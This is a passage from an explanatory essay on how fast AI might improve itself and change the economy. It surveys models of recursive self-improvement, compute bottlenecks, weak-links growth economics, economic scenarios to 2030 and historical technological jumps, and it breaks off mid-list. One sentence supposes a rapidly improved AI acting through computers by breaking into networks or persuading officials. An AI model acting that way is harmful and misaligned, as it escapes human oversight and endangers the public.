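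An explosion requires AI both to get more efficient and to learn new tasks. If it only gets more efficient, the tasks that still need people come to limit everything else. If it only learns new tasks, the company has to spread a fixed amount of computing power over more of them, and its supply of AI labour doesn't grow. Each kind of progress must have a return above 1, so the lower return determines whether an explosion happens.

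Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return by dividing the yearly growth in efficiency, 0.92 on a logarithmic scale, by the growth in research staff, 0.86. The result is 1.07, which means that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed to sustain the loop. His capability return is 3.45, well above the threshold. He then ran the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the runs. In another 37 percent, only the capability condition held, so slow efficiency gains prevented an explosion.

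Tadepalli warns against reading 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose and the data are too noisy for a precise figure. The finding that efficiency is the tighter limit is more robust, holding in 80 percent of runs. But his capability figure relies on the lengths of 96 test tasks. He assumes that the same pattern continues to longer tasks, so that each doubling of AI's time horizon (the length of task it completes half the time) automates about 60 percent of the research work still left to people. Those 96 tasks are weak evidence about projects that take a team several months. His model also omits the computing power that experiments need, which may limit the speed-up more than anything else.

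### What could slow the loop

AI researchers need computing power to test ideas as well as to run AI assistants. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers named computing power for large experiments, the time experiments take and collecting real-world data as likely bottlenecks. They also expected AI to design better experiments and catch subtle bugs. They disagreed about whether many small experiments could replace a few large ones, since some algorithms work at large scale but not at small scale.

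How much this matters depends on whether thinking can substitute for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a standard economic formula in which it can do so only to a limited extent. With one common setting, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times faster. That ceiling would stop the runaway, but only after a year's progress took less than two weeks. Davidson and Houlden use a formula without a ceiling, though extra labour still brings diminishing returns. If each human researcher were replaced with 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast, there would be 900 times as much research labour, but in their formula progress would be only 15 times faster.

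*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses a model to estimate how well research labour and computing power substitute for each other. According to Tadepalli, the estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution. With no substitution, a fixed stock of chips caps total research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then keep accelerating only if improvements got easier to find as software got better, and nobody has good evidence that they do. If they did, human researchers could eventually have set off an explosion without AI.

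Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points to a limit on the speed of progress that would remain even with plenty of chips. A robot factory could not double its productivity in ten minutes even if every engineer alive worked on it, because they would have to find, install and test each improvement before building on it. AI research also has steps that must happen in order, and a million AI researchers would have to avoid repeating one another's work. Better coordination tools can raise the limit, but someone has to develop them first.

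Trammell distinguishes three cases. If the tools for working in parallel improve as fast as research labour grows, the usual condition on r still holds. If they improve more slowly than research labour grows but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely. Historical estimates of r cannot show which case applies, because human research teams never grew fast enough to test the limit. In his model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one.

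#### Trials in the physical world

Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, studies how intelligence helps a researcher who has to test each idea. In his model, a cleverer researcher picks better ideas but cannot make a test run faster. The researcher reliably finds a productive idea in a share b of choices and chooses at random in the rest. If a share f of all available ideas is productive, the chance that any one tested idea is productive is b + (1 − b)f.

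Suppose b is 0.1 for an ordinary researcher and 0.9 for a superintelligent one. If half of all ideas are productive, the chances are 55 and 95 percent respectively, and superintelligence makes research only 1.7 times faster. If one idea in twenty is productive, the chances are 14.5 and 90.5 percent, and superintelligence makes research 6.2 times faster. The speedup can never exceed a factor of nine, the ratio of the two values of b.

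Luuk's simulations gave similar results. Superintelligence made research 8.6 times faster in a digital field full of bad ideas. It made research 8.9 times faster in a physical field with the same share of bad ideas, where each test took 100 times as long. Intelligence saves the most total time where tests are slow, because each bad idea it avoids would have taken so long to test. But the physical work still took about 95 times as long as the digital work, even for a researcher who always chose the best idea available.

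The fixed test time is an assumption, and a very capable AI might find quicker tests or replace some tests with simulations. Luuk also accepts that purely digital fields allow much faster trial and error. Improving AI software is mostly digital work, so slow physical trials would do little to stop the loop. They would mainly delay what comes after it, such as new drugs, materials and machines.

### The AI Futures Model

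AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind *AI 2027*, separates two skills that simpler models combine. One is coding, which lets a company carry out experiments faster. The other is research taste, the judgment that goes into choosing a direction, picking experiments and learning from the results. The model has three stages:

1. **Automating coding.** This stage ends with the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI. The model estimates how much effective compute that takes, and lets AI help speed up the research along the way.
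2. **Automating judgment.** This stage ends when an AI's research taste matches that of the best human researcher, so that the company no longer needs human researchers. It goes faster if AI already has good taste when coding is automated.
3. **Self-improvement without people.** AI does all the research from here on, and the stage ends as AI approaches the limits of intelligence.

Better coding matters less and less as the company runs short of computing power for experiments. An AI with better research taste gets more out of each experiment, which partly makes up for the shortage. In the fastest simulated takeoffs, improvements in taste alone make each doubling of AI capability quicker than the last. This requires taste to improve faster than good ideas become scarce. Some simulations go from full automation of research to superintelligence within months. In others, progress slows to a halt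 until the company has more chips.

Much of this depends on guesses. Nobody has observed research taste beyond that of the best humans, so the model extrapolates it. Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers, considers it the best available model of automated AI research but trusts it less on takeoff speed than on dates. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, points out that the dates are also sensitive to one parameter. It governs whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, and changing it can move the forecast date of the Automated Coder by about two decades. The AI Futures Project has since added forecasts based on uplift and revenue.

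In 2026 the project also began to account for the time it takes to retrain an AI system, which made its simulated takeoffs somewhat longer. A better training algorithm doesn't improve the AI systems already doing the research. The company has to train a new system with it, and the old one keeps doing the research until that training finishes. If a training run takes three months, this delay matters a great deal when software could double in two weeks, but hardly at all when doubling takes a year.

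A company can reduce the delay by using some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. Davidson and Houlden model this by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles, which uses up one extra doubling of software each time. In the worked example above, this delays the runaway from about 20 to 29 months when r is 2 and from 55 to 64 months when r is 1.2, so retraining proportionally lengthens the fastest takeoffs most. It hardly changed their overall forecast, in which the chance of fitting at least three years of progress into one was 57 percent with retraining and 56 percent without it.

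### What people outside the laboratories would see

If r is below 1, automated research produces a burst of AI progress, which then slows until further gains depend largely on new chips. Life outside AI research could still change a lot. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient software cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Existing abilities would become cheap and spread, which fits a visible run-up or gradual change better than a sudden break.

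Davidson and Houlden's central forecast falls between a speed-up that soon fades and an instant explosion. They give about a 60 percent chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of overall AI progress into one, and about a 20 percent chance that they would compress more than ten. Three years separated GPT-2, a 2019 model that wrote passable paragraphs, from ChatGPT, and this jump would start from AI that already matched human AI researchers. Outsiders might notice one or two startling releases that year, but most firms would have barely begun to use the first before a second arrived.

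With a much higher r, or with rapid gains in research taste, nearly all of the change could happen within a few months inside one company. Whether anyone else noticed would depend on what the company released or disclosed. The economy could look ordinary throughout, and daily life might change little for some time afterwards because physical trials are slow. But a system that could act through computers, for instance by breaking into networks or persuading officials, would not have to wait for those trials.

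Outsiders would also struggle to tell these cases apart early on. With a first doubling of six months, software would be about 3.8 times as efficient after a year if r were 0.9, and 4.4 times if r were 1.2. Estimates of past efficiency gains differ by far more than this gap, even though progress would slow down in the first case and keep accelerating in the second. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a 2026 report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that it may be difficult to detect an extreme intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out. It recommends collecting better indicators of how far AI companies have automated their own research, because the public evidence, including benchmark scores, is not enough.

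## Economic models of how fast AI changes daily life

People outside AI companies notice AI progress only when it affects their work, their bills or the services they use. Before a hospital can treat patients differently with a better diagnostic program, it has to test the program, connect it to patient records, train staff and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, based a general view of AI on delays like these in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They also class electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

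Their path from the laboratory to daily life has four stages. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, gives examples:

1. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model.
2. Firms turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in.
3. Early adopters start using the products, for instance to make simple apps for themselves.
4. Organisations, laws and habits adapt to the technology.

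Each stage moves at its own speed, and the slow stages hold back the fast ones because developers learn from how their systems perform in use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a close reading of the essay, contrasts AlphaZero with self-driving cars. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice and correction, but this took over two decades because they had to practice on real roads.

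People are slowest to adopt AI where errors do serious harm, and need less caution for tasks like drafting an email. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate when the company tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. A hospital with that experience will be slow to trust the next tool, even if it does well in tests.

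### Replies to the normal-technology view

Individuals have taken up AI very quickly. By August 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a computer cost far more than a chatbot, and that most people used AI so rarely that only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours involved it. That figure measures how little people used AI in 2024, but not how fast their use could grow. Someone who already has the software can go from using it once a week to using it all day without buying or installing anything.

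A more serious reply is that AI could do much of the work of adoption itself, as Astral Codex Ten also suggests. Second Thoughts adds that firms that adopted AI first could then outcompete cautious ones, much as Uber did when it disregarded taxi laws. New employees also face the obstacle Narayanan and Kapoor point out, that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, and most overcome it within months. Liability and safety law would be harder for an AI to get around, because it could be able to do a job and still not be allowed to.

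*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, reduces the dispute to whether AI will eventually do everything people can, including managing other AIs. Narayanan and Kapoor call their own view almost tautological, and note that people with the opposite view feel the same way about theirs.

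Since then they have allowed more for the possibility of a sudden break. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, said that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. Even then, he argued, no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, called advanced AI transformative and predicted that human and organisational change would limit its pace more than capability would. They also want serious institutional reform and more effort to help society withstand shocks. Their remaining disagreement with people who expect a sudden break is therefore narrower than the titles suggest, and is mostly about whether organisations would still change slowly after AI had learned to improve itself.

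### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose a process has 100 steps that each take a day and have to happen in order. If AI makes half of them instant, the process takes 50 days, so it runs twice as fast. A smarter AI that still handles only half the steps can't speed it up any further. The process runs ten times as fast if 90 steps become instant, and a hundred times as fast if 99 do. In general, when a share s of the steps becomes instant, the process runs 1/(1−s) times as fast.

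The table shows what happens if AI takes over three more steps every year.

| Year | Steps that are now instant | Speed compared with the start | Increase during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.03x | 3% |
| 17 | 51 | 2x | 6% |
| 24 | 72 | 3.6x | 11% |
| 30 | 90 | 10x | 30% |
| 32 | 96 | 25x | 75% |
| 33 | 99 | 100x | 300% |

AI progresses at a constant pace throughout, but the process speeds up by only 6 percent in year 17, when AI has already taken over half of it. The yearly increase doesn't reach 10 percent until year 24, and most of the total gain comes in the last three years. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the years of modest growth that AI had little effect or that growth would continue at the same rate.

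If world output followed this curve, takeoff would still be slow by Christiano's criterion, because output would double between years 26 and 30 and would not double in a single year until year 33. A sudden break requires AI to take over many steps at about the same time. If AI stalled for a decade at 51 steps and a new system then took over the rest within a year, growth during that decade would give no warning. An AI that could manage its own adoption might produce that pattern. When steps remain for unrelated reasons, such as a drug trial, a planning law or a shortage of electricians, AI is more likely to take them over one at a time.

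The formula assumes the remaining steps stay as slow as before. In practice, a firm can move staff onto them, run some in parallel or redesign the process to avoid them. So economists need to estimate how far an economy can work around its slowest parts.

### Weak links in the whole economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential and output is limited by the scarcest tasks, which they call weak links. If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, output would rise by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). When σ is 0.5, this simplifies to 1/(1−s), the same formula as for the 100 steps, except that s is now a share of spending.

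Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2 percent if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1 percent at the authors' preferred value of 0.3. They estimate that work people could do remotely on a computer makes up about a third of GDP. Making that work infinitely productive would raise GDP by 50 percent if σ is 0.5 and by 18 percent if it is 0.3. If σ were 0.75, GDP would more than triple.

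Those are one-off gains from automating a fixed set of tasks. Jones and Tonetti also model a loop in which automation produces more ideas, and ideas allow more automation. In one version, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have across American private business since 1950. Growth then reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent above their old trend. In the other version, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

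Three assumptions determine whether the model produces ordinary growth or an explosion: how easily tasks substitute for one another, how fast machines improve, and whether some essential tasks must always be done by people. The paper's examples of such tasks include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building. If 5 percent of tasks can never be automated and the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.3, infinite productivity in the other 95 percent multiplies output by about 3.6. Growth then falls back to the rate at which people's own productivity improves, assumed to be half a percent a year. If every task can eventually be automated, growth explodes. In the private-business version of the model, the two futures look identical for about 75 years, so people could not tell which one they were in even from decades of perfect growth statistics.

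The historical evidence behind these results is thin. Jones and Tonetti estimated how much of each industry had been automated by asking a ChatGPT research tool to list the industry's tasks and judge how automated each was at different times. They call this measurement "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of what the tool reported, the lower bound on the gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The argument about weak links would still hold, but the dates in the results are not very reliable.

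*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement over AI and growth to these weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's account but expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because it predicts earlier automation than Jones does. The computer industry, which Jones and Tonetti use as their extreme case, partly supports this objection. It is the fastest-automating industry they measured, but people did its research, and a general AI that did its own research could go faster.

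### Three scenarios to 2030

Jones also helped build a model with a much shorter horizon for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three scenarios for the United States, which are not forecasts and have no probabilities attached. It classes jobs in management, the professions, sales and offices as "cognitive", and 62 percent of workers hold such jobs.

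| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is in use | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
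| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Multiplying the first two rows of the table gives AI's share of the economy's work, which is 4 percent in the modest scenario (20 percent of 20 percent), 12 percent in the substantial one and 30 percent in the extreme one. All three scenarios start from an estimated 1.4 percent in mid-2026, so over three and a half years AI's share would have to grow about threefold to reach the modest scenario and about twentyfold to reach the extreme one.

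Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* compares the modest scenario to the internet, whose effect was hard to see in economic statistics. Few people outside the affected offices would notice the change. In the extreme scenario, nearly everybody would notice, because unemployment would exceed its peak after the 2008 financial crisis and electricians and carers would earn a third more than they otherwise would have.

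The economy looks much the same through 2027 in all three of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, and they say that nobody can yet rule any of them out. In their extreme scenario, the acceleration is visible as it happens, but the country's growth rises from nearly ordinary to 15 percent in two or three years.

The model leaves out robotics, financial crises and catastrophic risks. It also leaves out most of the feedback from AI research to better AI, although Anthropic expects that recursive self-improvement would likely drive the extreme scenario. The model accounts for any such acceleration only through the capabilities assumed in the table's first row. The authors therefore regard their estimate of AI's effect on innovation as a lower bound.

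Small differences in inputs have large effects in models of this kind. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two papers from 2024 that use the same formula. Daron Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect 20 percent of the economy, that firms would find it profitable in 23 percent of those cases, and that it would cut costs there by 27 percent. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put the three figures at 60, 50 and 40 percent. Their inputs are at most about three times Acemoglu's, but they estimate a productivity gain of 6.8 percent over ten years, compared with his 0.66 percent. Because the formula is the same, this tenfold gap comes from different assumptions about AI and firms.

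### Could growth reach double digits?

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think an explosion in AI capability is already happening. But they consider annual economic growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years, and 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline.

The two economists recommend thinking about levels before growth rates. Growth of only 4.7 percent a year would make people twice as rich in 15 years, which sounds dramatic. Growth of 16.6 percent would make them ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Thinking about levels is a useful check on careless forecasts, but it is weak evidence about the economy because people judge which levels are plausible from their experience of ordinary growth.

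Moll and Imas stress that standard theory permits an explosion. In a textbook model, adding machines brings diminishing returns because there are only so many workers to use them. If machines can replace the workers, that limit weakens or disappears. But an explosion in practice requires five assumptions to hold together:

1. AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI produces, instead of shifting to things that still need human work or scarce materials.
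3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
5. AI automates research, so technology improves explosively.

The second assumption applies the weak-links argument to consumer spending. If AI makes legal advice nearly free and people spend the savings on nurses and beachfront houses, further progress in legal advice adds little to growth. The third assumption gets less attention. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) criticises economic studies of AI, including the Anthropic scenarios, for concentrating on supply and rarely asking what people will want the extra productivity for. Investment could matter as much as demand. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* reports on a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde in which growth is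 one or the other depending on how saving responds.

The five conditions for an explosion are not independent. An AI able to automate the whole economy quickly could probably automate research too, so the first condition makes the fifth much more likely. Multiplying their separate probabilities, which would give 17 percent if each were 70 percent, therefore understates the chance that all five hold. The fifth may not even be necessary for a short burst of growth. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, growth reaches 15.4 percent even though AI's effect through research raises labour productivity by less than 1 percent.

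Moll has backed his view with a bet against the philosopher William MacAskill, set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). If American real GDP per person rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a year by the end of 2033, Moll will pay $40,000 to a charity that MacAskill's side would favour, working on AI safety or similar risks. Otherwise, MacAskill will pay Moll $10,000. Because growth is measured from the previous peak, a recovery from a recession would not count. Two other pairs made the same bet for larger sums. At these odds, the bet favours MacAskill if the chance of such growth is above 20 percent. MacAskill would win by 2030 in the extreme scenario, but Moll would win in the substantial one, even though its growth is faster than in any year of the 1990s boom.

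### The case for an explosion

People who expect explosive growth can start from the textbook model that Moll and Imas use, in which AI and robots remove the shortage of workers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) identify three sources of explosive growth: a workforce that can expand with investment, how fast it could expand, and the burst of output from automating many tasks in a short period. They consider nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and conclude that these do not decisively rule out a tenfold acceleration. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth surged more easily than expected in a model that the research group Epoch AI built to bring economists and AI practitioners together.

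Supporters also answer the weak-links argument by saying that bottlenecks attract the money needed to remove them. As AI makes everything else cheap, wages rise in the work that still needs people, and so does the reward for automating it. In Jones and Tonetti's model, full automation arrives when wages have risen far enough to make machines cheaper at every task. That pressure could be strong: in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, wages outside cognitive work are a third higher by 2030, though the model assumes that the use of robots never responds to higher wages.

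Double-digit growth also has precedents. In Asterisk's debate, Tamay Besiroglu points out that countries catching up with richer ones have achieved it many times. Those countries were mostly adopting existing technology, while an economy at the frontier would have to invent its own. Still, catch-up growth shows that factories, cities and working lives can change that fast when people know what to build.

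High wages won't remove every bottleneck. They give engineers a reason to build a robot electrician, but they don't shorten drug trials or make parents willing to leave their children in a kindergarten class run by a machine. The case for explosive growth is strongest if there are few such tasks and people can spend most of their money on other things, but nobody has measured whether people can shift their spending that way.

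Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that bottlenecks, or weak links, delay AI's benefits but may bring its risks forward, because breaking a single link can do great damage to the whole chain. By his estimate, an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering would add little to GDP, but someone could still use it to hack the financial system.

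## What earlier jumps in growth and technology show

The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for generations, which is extremely fast compared with most of human history. Most economists who doubt that growth will explode treat this rate as normal. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson describes the past two million years as three long periods of roughly steady growth.

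| Mode | Time the world economy takes to double | When the mode became dominant | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC | |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 2020 | 144 times |

The last date marks when the newer mode starts to contribute more than the older one in Hanson's formula, though factories were common long before 2020. He finds that industry and farming complemented each other, perhaps because better farming freed workers for factories, so the change from farming to industry was slow. Hunters and farmers competed for the same land and labour, so the change from hunting to farming was sharper relative to the pace of growth at the time.

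Hanson then calculates that if a fourth mode sped up growth about as much as the earlier ones did, the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. He is much less sure when this mode would arrive. Depending on what he assumes the modes have in common, the date comes out as 1976, 1996, 2067, 2075 or 2120.

He also describes how people would experience such a change if it first became noticeable in 2041. That year, the growth rate would rise by 6 percent of its usual value, for instance from 3 percent to about 3.2 percent. Within six years, the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. This assumes a transition as gradual as the one to industry. If it were as sharp as the one to farming, the new mode would go from barely noticeable to dominant in less than three months under the same formula.

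There are only two past transitions between economic modes, or three if one counts the earlier growth of animal brains as a mode, as Hanson does. His fit has also proved inaccurate. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of 11.6 percent a year, so an economy halfway to that mode in 2020 should have been growing by between 5 and 6 percent, not 3. Hanson himself had found that the same model, fitted to data from before 1900, predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century. It actually grew 37-fold. The prediction was too low mainly because the model put the transition to industry forty years too late.

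His more useful suggestion may be to look for something small that is growing much faster than everything around it, because a new growth mode would start that way, as AI output does in Christiano's calculation. For example, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took around a century to double.

### Why the present rate must end

In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky argues that physical limits make today's growth temporary. At 2 percent a year, the world economy doubles about every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

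Some readers replied that people might go on making life better without using more matter, and Karnofsky answered them in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. The original essay already grants that such an economy is imaginable, but only after a far more radical change in how people live than any so far, so either growth slows or life becomes unrecognisable.

Karnofsky considers three ways the phase could end. Growth could stagnate as people run out of discoveries and resources, it could explode, or a catastrophe could cause a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. An explosion would be brief, because an economy that doubled every year would reach similar limits within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month within 20.

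The argument is convincing about the very long run but gives almost no information about dates. If the phase were equally likely to end at any time in the next 8,200 years, the chance of its ending in the next thirty would be about 0.4 percent. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky addresses the objection that we could wait a few thousand years before worrying. He says he tries to see history as an observer billions of years old would. The present would look very strange to such an observer, but someone planning for the next decade needs a reason to expect the change soon.

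Karnofsky sees a precedent for a sudden break in the long acceleration of economic growth. His colleague David Roodman fitted a curve to past output that reaches infinity this century when extended. Karnofsky takes this to mean that output would grow as fast as physical limits allow. He acknowledges that people still debate whether Roodman chose the right kind of curve.

Curves of this kind have a poor record. The best simple hyperbola in Hanson's comparison reached infinity in 2004 and fitted the data much worse than his three modes did. He also cites a 1960 article in *Science* that extrapolated world population to infinity and gave the date in its title as Friday, 13 November 2026. That day passed last month, after decades of slowing population growth. Growth can thus accelerate for thousands of years and still stagnate in the next century, so the case for an early explosion has to rest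 on what AI can do.

### Has output ever jumped without a run-up?

Christiano's criterion can be used to check whether a fast takeoff would be unprecedented. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applies it to the whole history of world output, using longer timescales. For each doubling on record, the researchers measured how many years it took, then looked for an earlier doubling that took no more than four times as long. If there was none, the economy had sped up more abruptly than it would in a slow takeoff.

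They found two apparent exceptions:

- Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years.
- It doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, apparently without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years. This was when farming began.

The 300 years after 1300 were nearly a third exception. Output doubled in that time, without having doubled in the previous 1,200 years. But it had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200 and then declined, so the later doubling was partly a recovery. The industrial revolution fits the pattern Christiano would expect, because output had already doubled over longer periods before it first doubled quickly.

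Both exceptions fall where the data are worst. Most of the world output figures come from the economic historian Brad DeLong, who, as Hanson explains, started from rough population estimates and assumed a simple relation between population growth and output per person. A modest revision to the doubling time before 4000 BC, from 6,000 years to 4,000, could remove the first exception. Hanson used the same series for the farming era, so his sharp transition to farming and AI Impacts' two exceptions are largely the same evidence.

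Even if the exceptions are real, nobody alive at the time would have experienced a sudden break. A doubling over 1,000 years is growth of 0.07 percent a year, or about 2 percent in a generation.

### Sudden jumps in technology

Technologies have better records than ancient economies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) examined 38 trends, including the height of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the strength of chess programs. It measured each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it was. Suppose a machine's output had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If it is now 800, it has made 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, so the jump is worth 95 years.

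Twenty of the trends had at least one jump worth ten or more years of progress. In twelve, a jump was worth at least a century and the earlier trend was clear enough to make the jump surprising. Ten events caused all the jumps in those twelve trends. The researchers deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to jump, so they treat these figures as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are in similar technologies.

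Katja Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten events, six of which appear below.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | About five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but it ran at a loss |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Messages took hours instead of over a week, but the cable failed after about a month |
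| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing with a military load | 351 | About four times as fast as the fastest liners |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 | From about twice the power of TNT to about 4,500 times |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of crossing with a military load | About 500 | Moscow to New York in 24 minutes instead of 14 hours |
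| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 | From about 30 to over 90 degrees above absolute zero |

The jump to nuclear weapons stands out for its size and consequences. Chemical explosives had taken about a thousand years to become four times as powerful for their weight. Grace lists four features that might explain the jump. The bomb used a newly discovered source of energy, and the American government spent the equivalent of $23 billion in 2018 money on it. By the time people understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort, and a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material to work. But as far as AI Impacts could tell from weak data, the first bombs were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion.

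That fits a wider pattern in the data. The 16 trends that tracked one feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. The three that came closest to measuring overall value had none, though they were also the hardest to measure. This supports Cotra's reply about the Wright brothers, that jumps happen mostly in things few people are paying to improve. Neither of the two AI trends in the collection, chess ratings and the errors of image-recognition programs (including AlexNet), departed from trend by as much as ten years.

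The Atlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a jump. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners would be a few years later, but only for a few hundred feet. Over the next sixteen years aeroplanes got faster and flew farther. The record time for crossing the Atlantic didn't reflect these improvements until an aeroplane could fly the whole way, and then it reflected all the gains in speed at once. Intercontinental missiles developed in a similar way, and Grace thinks that someone watching rockets improve could have predicted the jump.

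AI might resemble the aeroplane if firms will not let it work unsupervised until it reaches some minimum reliability. Its other skills would keep improving in the meantime, and the economic effect would arrive late and all at once. Anyone who measured both reliability and skill could see this threshold coming, unlike Yudkowsky's hidden one.

Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterward. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a sudden advance in AI would be a reason to expect further rapid progress rather than a return to the old trend.

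### Forty years of electric motors

Electricity is the standard example of a technology that took decades to show its value. The economist Paul David argued this in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. As *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* recounts, he wanted to explain why computers had spread without doing much for productivity. In a longer version, *Computer and Dynamo*, David describes both the dynamo and the computer as general-purpose engines around which a whole economy has to reorganise.

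*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the steam-powered factory system that had to change. One engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines stood in rows beneath the shafts, even when the work called for a different arrangement. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop work in the whole building.

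Electric motors first drove factory machinery in 1883. Factories adopted them in three steps:

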